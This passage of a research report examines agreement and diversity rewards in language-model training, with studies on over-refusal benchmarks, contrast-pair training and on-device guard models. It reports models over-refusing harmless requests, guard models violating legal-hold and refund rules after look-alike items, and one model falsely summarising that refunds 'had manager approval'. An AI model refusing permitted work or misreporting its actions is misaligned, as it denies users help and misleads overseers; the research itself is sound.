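| Right 70% of the time | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agreement reward tends to move a model from the first row to the second, or from the third to the fourth. In the first case, it removes all the noise but adds a larger amount of bias. The argument for consistent errors therefore holds for scores and estimates, if training doesn't change their average, and for questions the model would have got wrong under every wording.

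Consistency can concentrate a model's errors on the same people, even when the total number of errors stays the same. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer may wrong nobody, but that the same arbitrary decision repeated across a sector can shut the same people out of many opportunities. Suppose ten employers use a model that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If the errors were independent, all ten employers would reject about six applicants in a million. If the model always made the same decision about the same person, they would all reject 300,000 in a million, although the total number of wrong rejections would be the same.

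Inconsistent errors help people who can try more than once. A job applicant needs only one employer to say yes, so scattered errors harm applicants less than consistent ones do. Someone who wants help building a bomb also needs only one answer, so Assistant B's scattered failures are more dangerous in that case. The preference for consistent errors is therefore easier to defend for refusals of harmful requests than for hiring, loans or refunds.

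Consistent errors are also harder for users to notice. In the first example, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, someone who asked the question both ways would get conflicting answers 46% of the time, which is a good reason to look further. After training, the answers would never conflict. The Con-RAG paper warns that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative and lead people to rely on it more.

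A developer who knows the right answers is in a better position than the user, because one prompt is enough to expose a consistent error, whereas finding an error that appears with only one wording of a request may take ten. Without known answers, disagreement between paraphrases is one of the few easy-to-get signs that something is wrong, and training for agreement removes it. Developers can still use it if they compare the model's answers to paraphrases before training and have people label the sets where the answers conflict.

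## When does training for agreement erase differences that matter?

A model that refuses every request is perfectly consistent, so it gets the highest possible score from any reward that measures only agreement. Consistency training can also push a model toward refusing everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered far fewer harmless requests after training on targets that were all refusals. A developer who wants a model to keep distinguishing between cases has to reward it for doing so.

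One option is a reward with two terms:

R = A + λS.

A is the average agreement rate within equivalence sets, S is the share of contrast pairs that the model separates, and λ is the weight on separation. In Anthropic's example about household gases, one equivalence set could contain ten wordings of the question about which chemicals to keep apart, and another could contain ten wordings of a demand for instructions to make the gas. Each prompt in the first set forms a contrast pair with a prompt in the second. In the table, λ is 1, and a pair counts as separated only if the model answers the harmless prompt and refuses the harmful one.

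| Model | Agreement | Separation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Complies with everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers the harmless set, refuses the harmful one | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuses the harmless set, answers the harmful one | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why the direction has to be specified. If any difference in treatment counted as separation, a model that refused the prompts it should answer and answered the ones it should refuse would also score 2. The developer therefore has to know which prompt in each pair the model should refuse.

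The discerning model gets the highest score, but training may not reach it. Let h be the chance that the model refuses a harmful prompt and b the chance that it refuses a harmless one. If it samples each answer independently, the average reward is

½[h² + (1 − h)²] + ½[b² + (1 − b)²] + λh(1 − b).

A model that refuses everything has h and b both equal to 1. If λ is 0.5 and the model starts answering 10% of harmless prompts, it gains 0.05 for separation but loses 0.09 for agreement, because its responses to the harmless set no longer all match. Training then pushes it back toward refusing everything. With h at 1, training moves the model toward refusing all harmless prompts if b starts above (1 + λ)/2, which is 75% in this example, and toward answering them if b starts below that. Once λ reaches 1, even a model that starts out refusing almost everything moves toward answering harmless prompts,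 provided it sometimes answers one during training.

### Tests built from contrast pairs

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that experts make small edits to test questions that change the right answer. In one example, a model sees a pair of photographs and has to judge whether the statement that one of them shows two matching chow dogs facing each other is true. Changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every version right, so the share of sets it passes is an all-pass rate for prompts that need different answers.

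Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten existing tests, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original questions. They preferred human experts to software because a program that could reliably change a question so that its correct answer changes would already need to be able to do the task. One person could produce 1,000 good examples in about a week. They also warn that although failing a contrast set reveals a fault, passing one can't show that the model draws the line correctly everywhere.

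Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, applied the idea to refusals. They wrote 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. They minimally edited safe prompts to make 200 unsafe contrasts, such as how to kill a person, which catch models that comply with everything. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It even objected to a question about where to buy a can of coke. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. One Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts but also complied with very unsafe ones.

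XSTest has become easier for newer models. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, refuses only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Results on such tests depend heavily on how the harmless prompts are written. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 new pairs generated with Claude Opus 4.6. Models almost never refuse a harmless prompt that openly mentions protection, such as a request to explain security measures. The new harmless prompts therefore use ambiguous, educational or narrative framing, and models refuse about 18–20% of them.

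*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, most of them at least a generation old. The table gives some of its results on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as well as some harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
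| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of only −0.03, so a developer can't infer one from the other. Models that refused more harmless prompts did not tend to offer better protection, and Qwen did well on both measures.

Models that over-refuse can also treat people unequally. On another test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. Its predecessor refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A model that reacts this way to a group's name fails both principles, because it treats a harmless message like an abusive one and helps some users less than others.

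### Training on both sides of the line

According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, over-refusal arises because training a model to refuse more harmful prompts tends to make it also refuse more harmless prompts that look like them. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured a severe case. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. After they trained it only on refusals, it refused 84.75% of the manipulation requests, up from 9.47%, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%.

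They then built contrast pairs by having software turn each harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless prompt on the same topic. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data, with a KL penalty that kept the model's responses to them close to its original ones. The table gives the results on 1,539 held-out pairs. Its last column adds the range of possible values for the share of pairs in which the model made the right decision on both prompts.

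| Training data | Harmful side refused | Harmless side refused | Both sides right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without harmless counterparts | 91.88% | 32.94% | 59–67% |
| With harmless counterparts | 87.72% | 4.16% | 84–88% |

Training on the pairs lowered refusals of harmful prompts by about four points, but the model handled at least 16 more pairs in every hundred correctly. The training scored each prompt separately, so it shows that contrast pairs are useful as data but doesn't test a set-level reward. The study also covers one topic and mainly one model, and the researchers acknowledge that whoever deploys the model has to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation.

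An equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts is not enough to produce this effect. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on such a mix, in which most of the harmless prompts are general tasks such as describing the mood of a poem. A model can use topic alone to tell these from a request to mock someone's disability. Only the prompts from OR-Bench, a tenth of the harmless set, require a finer distinction.

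*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gets closer examples by extracting the innocent parts of harmful training prompts and building harmless requests around them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) adds a loss that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts away from those of harmless prompts it wrongly refuses. This loss is also a separation term, but it applies to the model's activations rather than its answers.

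### A correct decision that leads to a wrong one

Even without training for agreement, a model can confuse two cases that look alike but differ, because it has just dealt with one of them. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that handle private files and payments on a user's device. A larger model in the cloud sends requests, and the small model, called the guard, decides whether to act on each item, skip it or ask the user.

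In one task, the guard deletes old files but must keep any that are under an active legal hold. Each queue has ten items, and the seventh is a file on hold. The queue has two versions that differ only in the third item. In one version it is an ordinary file, and in the other it is a look-alike, a file whose hold the legal department has lifted, so deleting it is correct. Two other tasks use the same design for refunds above an approval limit and for software packages that are still in use.

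A look-alike item made violations more common in all 13 open models tested. This would not happen if the guard judged every item by its own record, because the third item would then make no difference to the seventh. The table shows how often six of these models avoided acting on the restricted item.

| Model | Safe after an ordinary item | Safe after a look-alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
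| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| EXAONE 4.5 33B | 99.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% |

These figures use the sampling settings that produced each model's largest effect, so they are toward the high end. For two of the 13 models, the main result alone was not statistically significant, and the evidence rests on repeated runs. In most tests the models answered without reasoning first, but reasoning did not remove the problem. In a customer service test with reasoning on, Nemotron wrongly lifted a suspension in 237 of 384 cases after correctly lifting a similar one, compared with 18 after an unrelated change.

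A small risk of release also grows when the cloud model repeats a request. Over ten requests for the same restricted item, each in a new session, Nemotron's chance of releasing it at least once was 17.7% after an ordinary item and 74.7% after a look-alike.

To find out what the guard was copying, the researchers changed its history. They took sessions in which it had deleted the look-alike, replaced only that action with a skip, and ran the model again at the restricted item. The notice that lifted the hold stayed in place. The effect of the swap is the average of

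P(skip the restricted item | earlier action changed to a skip) − P(skip the restricted item | original history).

This would be about zero for a guard that checked each record. But in all seven models in the main swap test, the later action followed the earlier one. The same happened when the researchers changed the deletion to a question for the user. Because models tend to repeat themselves anyway, the researchers also made the swap at an ordinary item, which changed the rate of skipping only about a fifth as much. The guard was therefore mostly following its treatment of the similar item.

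Qwen3.5-4B wrongly approved a restricted $2,400 refund more often when it had already approved a refund for a closer amount. It never approved the restricted refund when no similar refund came first, but it did so 13.5% of the time after correctly approving one for $210 and 56.2% of the time after correctly approving one for $2,150. In its closing summary of another session, Qwen3.5-9B reported that two large refunds "had manager approval", although only one did.

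When the researchers wrote each item's status beside it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared in every model they tested. Repeating the rule helped less. This suggests that the guard has the rule but misapplies it to individual items. But the status note gives the guard the answer, and Tian and colleagues say it "locates the failure rather than fixing it". A company whose database records which files are on hold doesn't need a language model for that decision, since an ordinary program could block the deletion.

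Where no such record exists, the guard has to learn the distinction. The researchers trained eleven models to imitate Qwen3.8-27B on queues that contained both a restricted item and a released look-alike, in either order. Each queue also had a second version in which the item's restriction had been lifted, so the same record called for opposite actions in the two versions. After training, all eleven models were safe at least 99.9% of the time on new examples of the same tasks. They also acted on the look-alikes at least as often as before, so they had not become safe by refusing.

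The released look-alike was essential to the training. Granite was safe 81.8% of the time before training and 100% after the full version, but only 42.1% after training without the look-alikes. The results carried over less reliably to new kinds of task, where training removed only about 9% of the effect for Nemotron Cascade 2.

An agreement reward could teach the mistake these models make on their own. The two files differ by a short note in a tag, so software that builds equivalence sets from similarity scores, as ParaGuard's does, could easily group them. The twin queues suggest a safeguard, which is to pair each equivalence set with a near-copy that differs in the one fact the rule depends on.

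### Same treatment in different words

Agreement training can also remove harmless variety. Con-RAG rewards answers for sharing words, which suits a bank's instructions but would be a poor way to train a model to write birthday poems. Models' answers already vary less than many users would want. In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o 100 times to select a country from a list, and it chose Japan 75% of the time.

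Their method, GAPO, uses a set-level reward to pay for difference. The model answers one prompt several times, and each valid answer earns

1 − (f − 1/L),

where f is the answer's share of the valid answers in the group and L is the number of valid options. An invalid answer earns −1. With four options and eight valid answers, an option chosen five times earns 0.625 each time, and one chosen once earns 1.125. The researchers trained Qwen models on choosing from lists, then asked for things such as a city or a celebrity without giving a list. Over 500 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24. The effect on other abilities was mixed. On a test of school mathematics, its score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict marking of the answer's format but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under lenient marking.

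*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), designed for mathematical reasoning, instead measures how much each answer adds to the variety of its group. Software scores the group's variety from the similarity of the answers' embeddings, then removes one answer and scores the rest. The difference between the two scores is that answer's credit, which is multiplied by a chosen weight and added to its usual GRPO advantage. If two of three answers are identical and the third has nothing in common with them, the third gets a credit of about +0.42 and the identical answers get −0.27 each. With this addition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.8% on six mathematics tests, compared with 47.2% with ordinary GRPO. On number puzzles with several solutions, a smaller model found at least two correct answers to 415 problems, up from 351.

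The two methods differ in a way that matters for any set-level reward. GAPO feeds its reward into ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. With two answers to a prompt, a bonus for being different goes to both of them equally, so the subtraction cancels it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved that a bonus based on pairs in a group of K answers keeps only

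(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

of its intended weight. That is nothing for two answers, a third for four and three sevenths for eight. Anschel and colleagues had argued that their use of GRPO introduces no bias, and this result contradicts them, although their experiments show that a weakened bonus can still work. SetPO's credit avoids the problem. The same cancellation would affect a reward for agreement among answers to one prompt, but not PS-GRPO, which compares each answer only with answers to other wordings.

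The error matters in practice when the task calls for varied answers. Gao and colleagues trained a model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers over many attempts would match that country's spread of opinion. With two answers per question, ordinary GRPO made the model give the majority's answer nearly every time, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected version reduced it to 0.08.

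Whether variety between replies is welcome depends on what the standard covers. For a refund, it covers the decision and the reasons for it, so one reply can be brief and another can explain the policy to someone new to it. In a few cases the standard also covers the wording, as with an exam question or a legal warning that everyone should receive in the same form.

A developer who wants the same decisions in varied words can reward agreement on the label, such as "refusal", and give a separate bonus for variety in the text. Basing that bonus on embeddings alone would be dangerous. If seven of eight answers refuse a harmful request and one complies, the one that complies is probably the least like the others and would get the largest bonus. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a method called DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality by how much the answer differs from the rest of its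 group, and uses a trained classifier to disregard surface differences in wording. If the quality score for complying were zero, the harmful answer would get no bonus for being different.
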